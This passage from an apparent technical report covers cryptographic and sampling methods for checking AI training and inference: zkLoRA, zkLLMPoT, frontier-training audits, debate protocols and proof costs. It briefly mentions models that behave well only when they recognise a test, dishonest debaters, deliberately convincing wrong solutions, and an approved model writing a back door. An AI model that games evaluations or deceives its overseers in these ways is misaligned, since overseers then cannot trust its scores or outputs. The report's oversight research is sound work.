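At each step, the model predicts some training text, and a number called the loss measures how badly it did. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. Suppose a layer computed Y = XW, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The layer then needs two more matrix products:

gradient for X = G Wᵀ

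gradient for W = Xᵀ G.

For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass computes two more, each with as many multiply-adds as the original, so a training step does about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. The folding shortcut still works, but the prover also has to commit to the rounded gradients and use lookups for the derivatives of the activation function and of softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

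Full training also adds overhead because the prover must commit to the weights again after every update, whereas for inference it commits to them once. The optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, so the prover must commit to three new numbers per weight at each step. At Solberg's estimate of 0.23 nanoseconds per committed value, this takes 0.69 nanoseconds per weight. For a step with 4,096 tokens, an H100 at peak speed spends only 0.025 nanoseconds per weight on the training itself, so the commitments would take 28 times as long. With 4 million tokens per step, which is realistic for pre-training, they would add only about 3% to the training time.

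Training steps must run in order, but a developer who has saved the intermediate weights can prove many steps in parallel. Recursion then combines the proofs and checks that each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. This reduces the time needed to produce the proof, but not the total computation.

Floating-point arithmetic is also harder to avoid in training than in inference. A provider can convert a finished model to integers for inference, but a developer would have to train with integers from the start. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, states that no frontier model currently does all its pre-training in 8-bit integers. The order of additions on a GPU can vary, and chips from different makers accumulate and round differently. If either difference changes one weight slightly,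 every later training step starts from different numbers.

### Measured fine-tuning systems

Two systems for language models reduce the work to be proved by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank (the narrow dimension) of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The frozen weights need no new commitments and no gradients of their own, but the backward pass must still go through them to reach earlier layers.

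*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the first of these systems, now called VeriLoRA. It proves the forward pass, backward pass and weight update for one training example, while hiding both the model and the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, Verifiable Fine-Tuning. Provers for full training, in which every weight changes, have handled only much smaller networks. One of them, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10 million parameters, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

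| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per step | Factor over the plain step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | – | 882 s | – |
| VeriLoRA | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | One A100 | 122 s | about 140 |
| VeriLoRA | OPT, 13 billion | One A100 | 249 s | – |
| VeriLoRA, timed by Xia and colleagues at 2,048 tokens | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | One A100 | 253 s | at most about 1,400 |
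| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, ranks 8 and 16, 2,048 tokens | not stated | 2–4 GPUs with 80 GB each | 16.8–31.2 s | – |

VeriLoRA's overhead is usually given as a factor of about a thousand, but it depends heavily on the baseline. Its developers timed the plain step for the 3-billion-parameter model at 0.89 seconds, which gives a factor of only 137. Xia and colleagues report a factor of 11,100 for the 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, which implies a plain step of 23 milliseconds. A step for the whole model would take at least 0.18 seconds, because the two passes need about 29 trillion multiply-adds and an A100 can do at most 156 trillion a second. The baseline therefore probably covered only part of the model. With the whole model as the baseline, the factor is at most about 1,400, and about 700 if the GPU reaches half its peak speed. A thousand is thus a reasonable round number for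 long inputs and efficient training software.

VeriLoRA takes another 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the model, but it does this only once if the commitment covers just the frozen weights. Checking took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step in Liao and colleagues' tests, while Xia and colleagues measured 12 to 47 seconds.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning proves more about the whole run. The developer first commits to the data set and the training rules. Each proof shows that the examples came from that data set and that the optimizer followed the rules. Recursion combines the proofs for all the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples. Fixed-point arithmetic raises the model's perplexity by 2 to 3%. One pass through the main data set of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, which would take 15 to 27 hours to prove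 at the reported speeds.

Those speeds are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's. Without the model's size or the time of a plain step, we can't calculate an overhead factor. Akgül and colleagues' formula for the size of the proof's circuit has terms for the trainable weights and for attention, but none for multiplication by the frozen weights, which is most of the work in a LoRA step, so it is unclear how fully the proof checks the frozen part of the model.

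### Proving the result instead of the process

Liang and colleagues avoid proving the backward pass. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on test data that an auditor chooses. Suppose a developer claims to have adapted a model to medicine. The auditor first decides how to score the model, for example by its loss on medical text, and what range of scores to accept. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so it can't train the model on those passages after seeing them. The developer runs the model on the passages and proves the resulting score without revealing the weights.

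The difference in loss between a specialised model and an ordinary one can be large enough for such a test. Liang and colleagues cite an adaptation to biomedical text that lowered the loss from 1.32 to 0.99. The auditor could also compare losses for two groups of people to test fairness, or score how reliably the model refuses harmful requests.

Proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the proof covers only a forward pass. On one A100 with a 512-token input, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The one-time commitment to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate per parameter, would take about half an hour for the largest. These are estimates for a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed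 the operations separately on synthetic data, interpolated some of the results and added them up.

Softmax takes 56 to 64% of the proving time for the smaller models. With 32 attention heads and 512 tokens, each layer has 32 × 512², or 8.4 million, attention scores, and the prover splits each one into several digits and looks up every digit in a table. Proving time also grows with the amount of test data, so proving 100 passages separately would take about 3.6 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. Newer inference provers could probably be much faster, since the best need roughly a thirtieth of the time per parameter and token.

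A valid proof does not show what data the model was trained on, how many steps the training took or how much computing power it used. The developer might have used forbidden data or copied the model from someone else. The developer also knows the scoring rule before it commits, so it can train for that kind of test even though it hasn't seen the passages.

### A proposal for frontier training

Rules on frontier AI often depend on facts about the training run that a test score can't establish. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on developers to report their own totals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check such reports, which they also intend for use in future international agreements. They aim to add only 2 to 10% to the cost of training and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take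 about 36 months.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure. During the run, it makes the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order so that it can later reproduce every step exactly. It also hashes six sets of values in each layer. A device on the network hashes the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened.

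The auditor then picks steps and values at random. The developer reruns those steps from saved weights and uses a zkVM to prove that the chosen values are correct. For each matrix product, the proof checks 4,605 random entries of the result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. Checking an attention output takes more work, so the proof samples only 500 of them. If 1% of the attention outputs are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.7%.

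### Whether the overhead target is plausible

The overhead is low because very little of the run is proved. If proving a computation takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, proofs that use 1% of the training compute can cover only one step of a 100,000-step run.

The proposed prover is much less efficient than that because it checks the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs actually performed. The folding shortcut rearranges sums, which changes how they round, so the prover has to work through the multiply-adds behind each sampled entry one by one. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a "full-step" proof would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. It covers only 2,048 tokens, which one H100 at half its peak speed could process in about 10 seconds. The overhead is therefore more than 2 million times, even though the proof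 checks fewer than one in 8,000 of the multiply-adds.

Even so, sampling keeps the cost low. For a $100 million run, the proposed plan of ten full-step proofs and 10,600 narrower ones would cost $326,000, or about 0.3% of the budget. That estimate assumes each GPU proves a million constraints a second, which could be too optimistic for floating-point circuits. But the tensor-core prover described earlier handles 156 million multiplications a second, so large savings may also be possible.

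Sampling works well for detecting large violations. If a developer secretly trains on twice the declared amount of data, half the steps use undeclared examples, and seven random checks of the inputs have a 99% chance of detecting this. Detecting an excess of 10% with the same probability takes 49 checks, and an excess of 0.1% takes about 4,600. Sampling is therefore suited to enforcing limits on total computing power. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for this purpose would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. Sampling is much less effective against a developer who changes a few steps of a long run.

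Most of the overhead comes from the changes to training itself. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, forcing a fixed order of addition slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192. Hashing added 1.6 to 3.3% with the existing code, for a total of about 3 to 11.5%. The proposal assumes that better code will reduce the hashing overhead to 0.5 to 1.5%. Splitting individual matrix products across several GPUs, as large runs usually do, could add another 6 to 10% until someone writes a faster routine for combining the results in a fixed order. A working system described by Xia and colleagues, which commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and rechecks samples in trusted hardware, slows training by 11 to 36%. An overhead of around 10% looks achievable, but nobody has demonstrated a single-digit figure at frontier scale.

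The schedule is more doubtful. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. If this is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also expect hardware faults to cause 100 to 1,000 silent miscalculations in a run of this size, and an honest developer could not prove a value corrupted by one.

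The first version would also cover only models that are trained at a single site and are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, and developers increasingly improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored outputs. The protocol needs extensions to handle either, so even a proof of concept that arrives on time may not cover how developers train their leading models.

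## What a proof of execution tells an overseer

The provers described so far show that a computer carried out a stated computation correctly. Someone who oversees an AI system usually also wants to know whether its work is any good. Suppose a company has a model write a function that sorts payments by date. Three different proofs could come with the function:

- A proof of origin shows that a particular committed model wrote it.
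- A proof of a check shows that it passed a particular set of tests.
- A proof of correctness shows that it meets a formal specification, for example that it returns the same payments in date order for every possible list.

A well-regarded model can write a faulty function, and a faulty function can pass its tests. A correct function is correct whoever wrote it.

### Which model produced the answer

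A proof of origin rules out substitution and tampering. Anthropic gives the examples of a routing service that secretly switches to another model to save money and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. Neither could supply a valid proof for the changed reply. Generating such a proof takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much GPU time as running the model.

The proof is just as valid if the reply is false or the model is trying to deceive its user. The proof's value to an overseer depends on what people already know about the committed model. If an auditor has spent a month testing that model's weights, the proof shows that the findings apply to the model that wrote the reply.

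Anthropic also suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would leave a serious gap, however, because a proof covers only the computation it comes with. A company could prove that an approved model wrote every reply to its customers and still run an unapproved one internally.

### Whether a check passed

Suppose the tests for the sorting function take 10^10 processor instructions. The table compares the cost of running them with the cost of proving the run in a zkVM. The costs are based on OpenVM's speed on the CoreMark benchmark and the earlier hourly prices of $0.036 for a processor core and $0.50 for a GPU.

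| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests on one core | 3.3 seconds | $0.00003 |
| Prove the run on one GPU | 8.6 minutes | $0.07 |
| Prove the run on 64 GPUs | 10 seconds | $0.09 |

The less compute-intensive proof takes about as much computation as 2,100 reruns, so an overseer who has the function and the tests should normally run them instead. A larger test suite doesn't change this ratio, because the computation needed for proving and for rerunning grows together. Many real test suites also use the network, the clock or several threads, and someone would have to rewrite them as deterministic programs before proving their execution.

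As with Sable's proofs, the overhead is worthwhile if many people want to check the same run or the overseer's computer is too small to repeat it. A proof is also useful when the overseer isn't allowed to see everything, but it then has to be zero-knowledge. For example, the company might want to keep its code secret, or an outside tester might want to keep the tests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

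Passing the tests is limited evidence that the function works, since random tests easily miss rare faults. A model with advance access to the tests could write a function that returns stored answers to them. To prevent this, the overseer can choose the tests after the company has committed to the function.

In some checks, a language model makes the judgement, as when a grader model scores essays. Proving such a check means proving the grader's run, which carries the overhead of a proof of origin, and the overseer still has to trust the grader's judgement.

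### Linking a test score to hidden weights

A developer can support a published test score by combining a proof of origin with a proof of a check. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a general system for this. The developer publishes a hash of its secret weights, runs the model on a test set and proves every run. Anyone can then confirm that a model whose weights match that hash earned the score.

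Customers also need to know that they are using the same model. A customer who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that it was computed with weights that match the published hash. Challenging a few replies at random makes it risky for the provider to regularly substitute another model.

The developer has to decide how much to reveal. The simplest package contains all the model's outputs, and a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. But it lets auditors look for problems that the developer did not report, such as a face-recognition model that is less accurate for some groups. A further proof can hide the outputs and reveal only the score, but then auditors cannot look for such problems.

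In 2024, this was practical only for tiny models. Each proof for a small network took 0.3 seconds. Proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Proving a 100-token answer would have taken 77 hours, although many machines could have shared the work. Sable now proves 4,096 tokens in 90 seconds for a model with 130,000 times as many parameters, but it doesn't hide the weights.

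FlashProve does hide them, and its default mode proves one next token, which suits multiple-choice exams. At the earlier estimate of 0.64 cents per window, proving all the answers to a 14,000-question exam, about the size of MMLU, would cost about $90 if each question fits into FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens. Scores on coding tests are harder to prove because they depend on running the code that the model writes. South and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to keep that code secret has to prove both that the model generated it and that it ran correctly.

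Later projects have applied the idea in other settings:

- *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) is for groups that train a shared model without pooling their data. Each member proves that the model's error on its own data is below a threshold, without revealing the exact figure. For a model that reads handwritten digits, a proof takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to produce and 0.3 to check.
- *ZK-SR117* (2026) lets a bank prove that its lending model meets fairness thresholds agreed with a supervisor. The design includes a separate commitment to the weights, but the prototype lacks one. It shows only that "some circuit compiled from some weights" produced the statistic, so the examiner cannot compare those weights with a commitment the bank publishes elsewhere.
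- *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves the calculation of common text-quality scores while hiding the model's outputs. Unless the vendor adds a proof of origin, it could feed the tool text from a better model.

Even with a complete proof, a score is only as informative as the test behind it. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions unless an auditor chooses them after the developer commits to the model, as in zkLLMPoT. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also earn a valid score.

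### Whether the answer meets a specification

With a proof of correctness, the overseer no longer has to trust the model or the choice of tests. Most of the work goes into finding the proof. A program such as Lean can then check it step by step without cryptography.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest example so far. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof runs to 129 pages. In 1993, two months into the original review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took Wiles a year to close. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced a version of the proof that a computer can check, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

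Dozens of Claude agents wrote this version in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which and helps agents choose what to prove next. A person gave only occasional instructions about priorities.

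Lean accepted the proof, which assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. This comparison was necessary because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

Anyone who doubts the theorem can check it by running Lean, so proving which model wrote those 6 billion tokens would add nothing to confidence in it. At Sable's price of $16 per million tokens, that proof would cost about $96,000, and more for a model with over 32 billion parameters.

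Proving overhead matters again only if the recipient can't run the checker or isn't allowed to see the proof. In that case, the author could run the checker inside a zkVM. At OpenVM's speed, each hour of checking on one processor core would take about 155 GPU-hours to prove and cost around $77, assuming the checker fits in the zkVM's memory.

A proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, which may omit something important. For example, if the specification for a function that sorts payments requires only that the output be in date order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Such omissions can be harder to notice in the specification of a large program, which can be long and new, than in a short statement like Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians have studied for centuries.

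### Prover costs in theories of oversight

Whether every clause of a contract is fair depends on human judgement, so no specification can settle it. Theorists model that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can write as equations. The methods used so far can't handle an oracle because they start by turning the whole computation into equations.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses two competing models. One writes out its full reasoning, the other marks a step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. For reasoning with T steps, the number of human judgements does not grow with T, and the honest model does work proportional to T log T, where log₂ T is about 20 for a million steps.

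As with the early provers, the constants matter. People often disagree, so the protocol estimates how likely a person is to accept the disputed step. Even when errors in this estimate are not magnified in the final answer, the published version takes

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a practical system might need far fewer, but "a constant number" does not mean that a few will do. The honest model must also write out an argument that people could check in full.

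The models don't have to write everything out if they break a claim into parts and debate only one of them, but a model may not know which part to challenge. Suppose a number is the product of two large secret primes. A dishonest model says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but it can't find the range that contains the factor.

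*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has the opponent estimate the probability that each claim is true. Here the opponent gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The dishonest model must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, which it can't do reliably without knowing which range contains the factor.

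The theorem bounds the honest opponent's work relative to the dishonest model's. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original. If each claim has q parts, the bound includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two parts but about 10 billion for ten. Honest arguments must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are not stable enough.

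Debate also assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single model is sometimes enough. Earlier work had proved that a single model is not enough in general, because an answer may depend on every human judgement being right. But if the answer would stay the same after changing any 1% of the judgements, the overseer needs to check only on the order of 100 of them, however many the task involves. The model handles the rest with an interactive proof, so it again has to do cryptographic or algebraic work on top of the task.

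For tasks with a precise right answer, a model can learn to supply its own evidence. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, it could answer 12 and add that

1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12.

A model that gives 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 can support its answer by adding that 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. The equation shows that any number dividing both 84 and 36 must also divide 12, and 12 divides both, so the answer is right. This evidence takes only a few extra tokens. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier with such evidence. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, but the model only has to succeed on most inputs. If the model convinces the verifier 90% of the time and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, at least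 89% of the model's answers are correct. When the model fails to convince the verifier, the user has to try again or find a better model.

In other tasks the verifier is a model that has to learn what a good argument looks like. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the small model would learn to detect them. People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the honest ones.

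Training for this kind of legibility produced a model that was substantially more accurate than the original, but less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions became hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax" and suggest that a model could avoid it by reasoning freely and then writing a separate proof for the reader, which would take more computing but not reduce accuracy. Their training method worked with verifiers that used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power, but not with much smaller ones or one of equal size. It offers no guarantee against kinds of deception that the researchers did not try.

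### The argument over provable safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for demanding proofs wherever possible. They argue that even a superhuman AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof that a system obeys a safety rule should hold however clever the system is. People don't need to understand how an AI found the proof, because a simple program can check it.

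The usual reply is that most of the properties people care about have no formal specification. Nobody knows, for example, how to write "this advice is honest" as a theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this point about interactive proofs, which apply only to tasks with precise mathematical definitions. They note that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, yet only human judgement can decide whether a contract does what its drafters intended.

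Supporters of proofs can answer that many useful safety rules are precise. A developer could prove that a program never reads memory belonging to another program, or that an AI agent's software sends data only to approved addresses. Developers can use such rules to limit the damage a system can do without having to define good behaviour. But such a proof applies to a mathematical description of the computer, which could be wrong if the hardware is faulty or someone overlooked a connection.

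The Fermat project weakens the objection to this programme that formal proofs take too much human labour. According to Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions also formalised a smaller result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. Specifications are still difficult to write, so overseers have the strongest case for demanding a proof of correctness when the specification is much shorter and easier to understand than the work it describes.

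## What proofs would cost a developer in competition

A company that proved every answer from its model would need about 50 times as many GPUs as a rival that proved none. Few customers would pay for that, so a company with competitors has to prove only some of its answers or find a cheaper way for others to check them.

If the company proves a fraction *q* of its responses at an overhead factor of κ, measured in GPU time, the proofs add

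qκ × the normal inference bill.

Sable's factor is about 50. FlashProve's is 94 at the heaviest load that Pogorelec reports. The factor of 10 in the table is hypothetical.

| Share of responses proved | κ = 10 | κ = 50 | κ = 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000% | 5,000% | 9,400% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 9.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.94% |

If proving a response costs 50 times as much as generating it, a company that spends $100 million a year on inference would pay another $5 billion to prove every response, but only $5 million to prove one in a thousand.

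Another cost doesn't shrink with *q*. Sable and FlashProve can prove only replies from an integer version of the model. The company doesn't know in advance which replies it will have to prove, so it must serve that version to everyone. Under heavy load, ordinary 8-bit software ran 1.7 times as fast as Sable's. Switching to the integer version could therefore raise the whole bill by 70%, far more than the cost of proving one reply in a thousand. Better serving software could close some of this gap.

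### Catching a cheat with a random sample

Suppose a provider secretly answers a share *p* of requests with a cheaper model. It cannot produce valid proofs for those replies, so a demand for *n* proofs of randomly chosen replies exposes it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the replies are dishonest, 299 proofs give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The table uses a cost of 6.4 cents per proof, which is Sable's cost for 4,096 tokens.

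| Dishonest share | Proofs for a 95% chance | Cost | Proofs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $2 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | $19 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $192 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1,917 | 46,050 |

The number of proofs needed hardly depends on how many replies a provider sends, which favours large companies. If proving a reply costs 50 times as much as generating it, making 299 proofs a day adds 1.5% to the bill of a provider that sends a million replies a day, but 150% to the bill of one that sends 10,000. The smaller provider could spread its 299 proofs over a month and pay only 5% more, but it might then cheat for weeks before anyone noticed.

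A sample of all traffic also gives each customer little protection. Suppose a thousand customers each receive a thousand of the million daily replies, and each wants a 95% chance of detecting 1% fraud among them. Each customer needs about 258 proofs (fewer than 299, because the sample is about a quarter of that customer's replies). The provider would then have to prove about a quarter of its traffic, which would add about 1,300% to its bill.

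Sampling works only if the provider commits to every reply before anyone draws the sample. The provider could send each customer a signed hash of the prompt, the reply and the random number used to generate it, and publish a Merkle root of all the day's hashes. An auditor would then choose replies unpredictably, because a provider that knew the choice beforehand could run the advertised model for those replies alone. Customers also have to check that their own hashes appear under the root, or the provider could leave out the dishonest replies. If the provider doesn't supply a proof for a chosen reply, the auditor has to treat it as a failed proof.

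In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya borrows a rule for deterring cheats from cryptography. A cheat who wants to stay hidden is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

Very few proofs may be enough to deter an ordinary company from cheating. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its million daily replies, saving one cent on each, and would lose $1 million in contracts if discovered. It gains $100 a day, but a single random proof each day has a 1% chance of exposing the fraud, so the expected loss is $10,000 a day. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from secret AI work might accept almost any penalty, and detection would then have to be almost certain.

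False alarms complicate deterrence. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was fraud, a bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If one honest proof in 10,000 failed, a provider making 299 a day would have a failure about once a month. If auditors excuse such failures, cheats can pass off fraud as an accident, but treating every failure as fraud will punish honest companies. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest.

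### When one bad response does the harm

Sampling can expose a provider that cheats regularly, but it offers almost no protection against a single altered reply. Suppose an attacker breaks into a server and alters one reply in a million, so that an AI agent adds a back door to a bank's software. The chance that the sample includes this reply is *q*, the fraction of replies proved. Proving one reply in a thousand adds 5% to the bill and misses the attack 99.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the provider would have to prove 95% of its replies, which would add 4,750% to the bill.

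Even a successful check would probably come after the bank had installed the software. The attacker also has little reason to fear a penalty that falls on the provider. And the proof would still be valid if the approved model wrote the back door itself.

A better approach is to prove every action in a small, dangerous class. Suppose an agent takes a thousand actions, two of which send money. If each action takes the same computation, proving both payments adds 10% to the bill and reveals any altered payment. Ordinary software should decide which actions need a proof, for example by requiring one for every payment above $10,000, because a provider that chose for itself could label a risky action harmless.

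In practice these proofs would cost more than average, because a payment may come at the end of a long task and the proof has to cover all the text the model read before making it. With Sable, a proof for 16,384 tokens costs more than four times as much as one for 4,096, and the agent would have to wait over six minutes for the longer proof before sending the money.

### Later proofs and smaller models

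When a proof isn't needed immediately, the provider can generate many in a batch. FlashProve needs less than a sixth as much GPU time per window when it proves 24 windows together as when it proves one alone. The provider can also wait until demand is low and use GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal discussed below, includes an invented example of how an AI company might divide its computing power. Serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. If the company could use all the idle machines for proofs, and each proof took 50 times as much computing power as the reply itself, it could prove about one customer reply in 136 without buying more machines. The real share would be lower, since "idle" here includes machines that are out of service or not yet running.

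A smaller model also makes each proof cheaper. At Sable's speed per parameter, proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 23 seconds and cost 1.6 cents. The overhead factor would not fall, and might rise, because narrow models have more committed values per parameter. But a proved answer from the small model would cost about as much as 13 unproved answers from a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 51 for a proved answer from the larger model.

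This could suit narrow jobs, such as screening requests for misuse. Even there, a company would probably have to limit its proofs to a sample of runs. In the same invented example, the screening models use 4% of the company's computing power. If proving a run takes 50 times as much computing power as the run itself, proving every screening run would take twice the company's total.

### Re-running the work

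The simplest substitute for a proof is to run the model again and compare the results. Re-running 299 replies costs about 27 cents, roughly a seventieth of the $19 that Sable proofs cost.

However, the outputs have to be reproducible, and the order of additions on a GPU can change them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that mixture-of-experts models may send the same token to different experts. A prototype presented at the meeting overcomes these problems.

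The person re-running the model also needs its weights, which most leading companies keep secret. Cankaya's design, meant for an agreement between rival governments, tries to solve this without proofs:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables record hashes of the traffic. The inspecting government receives only the hashes.
2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching data into an isolated facility on its own site.
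3. Computers in the facility re-run the work and release only facts that both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether an approved model did it.

Neither government has to trust a chip the other made, because devices from different suppliers repeat the security-critical steps and compare their results. Guards and sensors watch for tampering. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

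TOPLOC, a 2025 method associated with the company Prime Intellect, makes checking by re-running more tolerant of rounding. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of the largest activations in the model's last layer. A checker then runs the finished text through the model once and accepts small differences from the fingerprint. The provider can keep its ordinary floating-point model, but it must still share the weights with the checker.

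Fingerprints of this general kind can be very sensitive to changes in a model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that models assign to possible next tokens. Rounding on GPUs changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9, while converting the model to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499 and one step of fine-tuning by at least 471. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

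### Trusted hardware

Some processors and AI chips can sign a statement about the software and model they have loaded, and keep the data encrypted while they work. Anyone can check the signature almost instantly, and the chip runs the model at a practical speed.

A checker who relies on a chip's secret keys has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages the keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such chips also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

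A bank that buys AI services from a well-known cloud company may accept these risks, but they are much harder to accept between hostile states. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust a chip maker to resist a foreign government or its own.

### Opening random paths

A full proof takes extra computation partly because it accounts for every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a few steps. The provider commits to all the activations from a run and, separately, to the model's weights. The client picks one number in the output at random and asks for every activation and weight that went into it. After checking the arithmetic, the client picks one of those activations at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

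Checking isolated activations would be less effective than checking a complete path. When Anchuri and colleagues compared different models, discrepancies usually appeared only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would tend to pass. A complete path includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds but makes the proofs somewhat larger. In experiments with an image classifier and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the test caught every substitute model whose behaviour differed greatly from the original's. Several attempts to forge a matching set of activations also failed.

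But the mathematical guarantee covers only a provider that honestly runs some other model. A provider could start from the right model's run and tamper with the output. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have very little chance of detecting subtler tampering with a language model's output, and they leave the problem open. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values. It is best suited to catching companies that routinely substitute a cheaper model to save money, since repeated queries raise the chance of detection.

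The same study describes a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of them honest. If their answers differ, they compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a computation of a billion steps, about 30 rounds isolate one disputed step, which the client can check alone. The protocol requires two ordinary runs instead of a proof, but the client has to trust that the servers are not working together.

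### Hiding test questions in the prompt

Pal and colleagues consider a user who already encrypts prompts so that the provider can run the model without reading them. The user adds a few test tokens at random positions, set up so that they don't affect the real text. A trusted party has calculated the correct scores for these tokens beforehand. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it can't use the right model on those alone.

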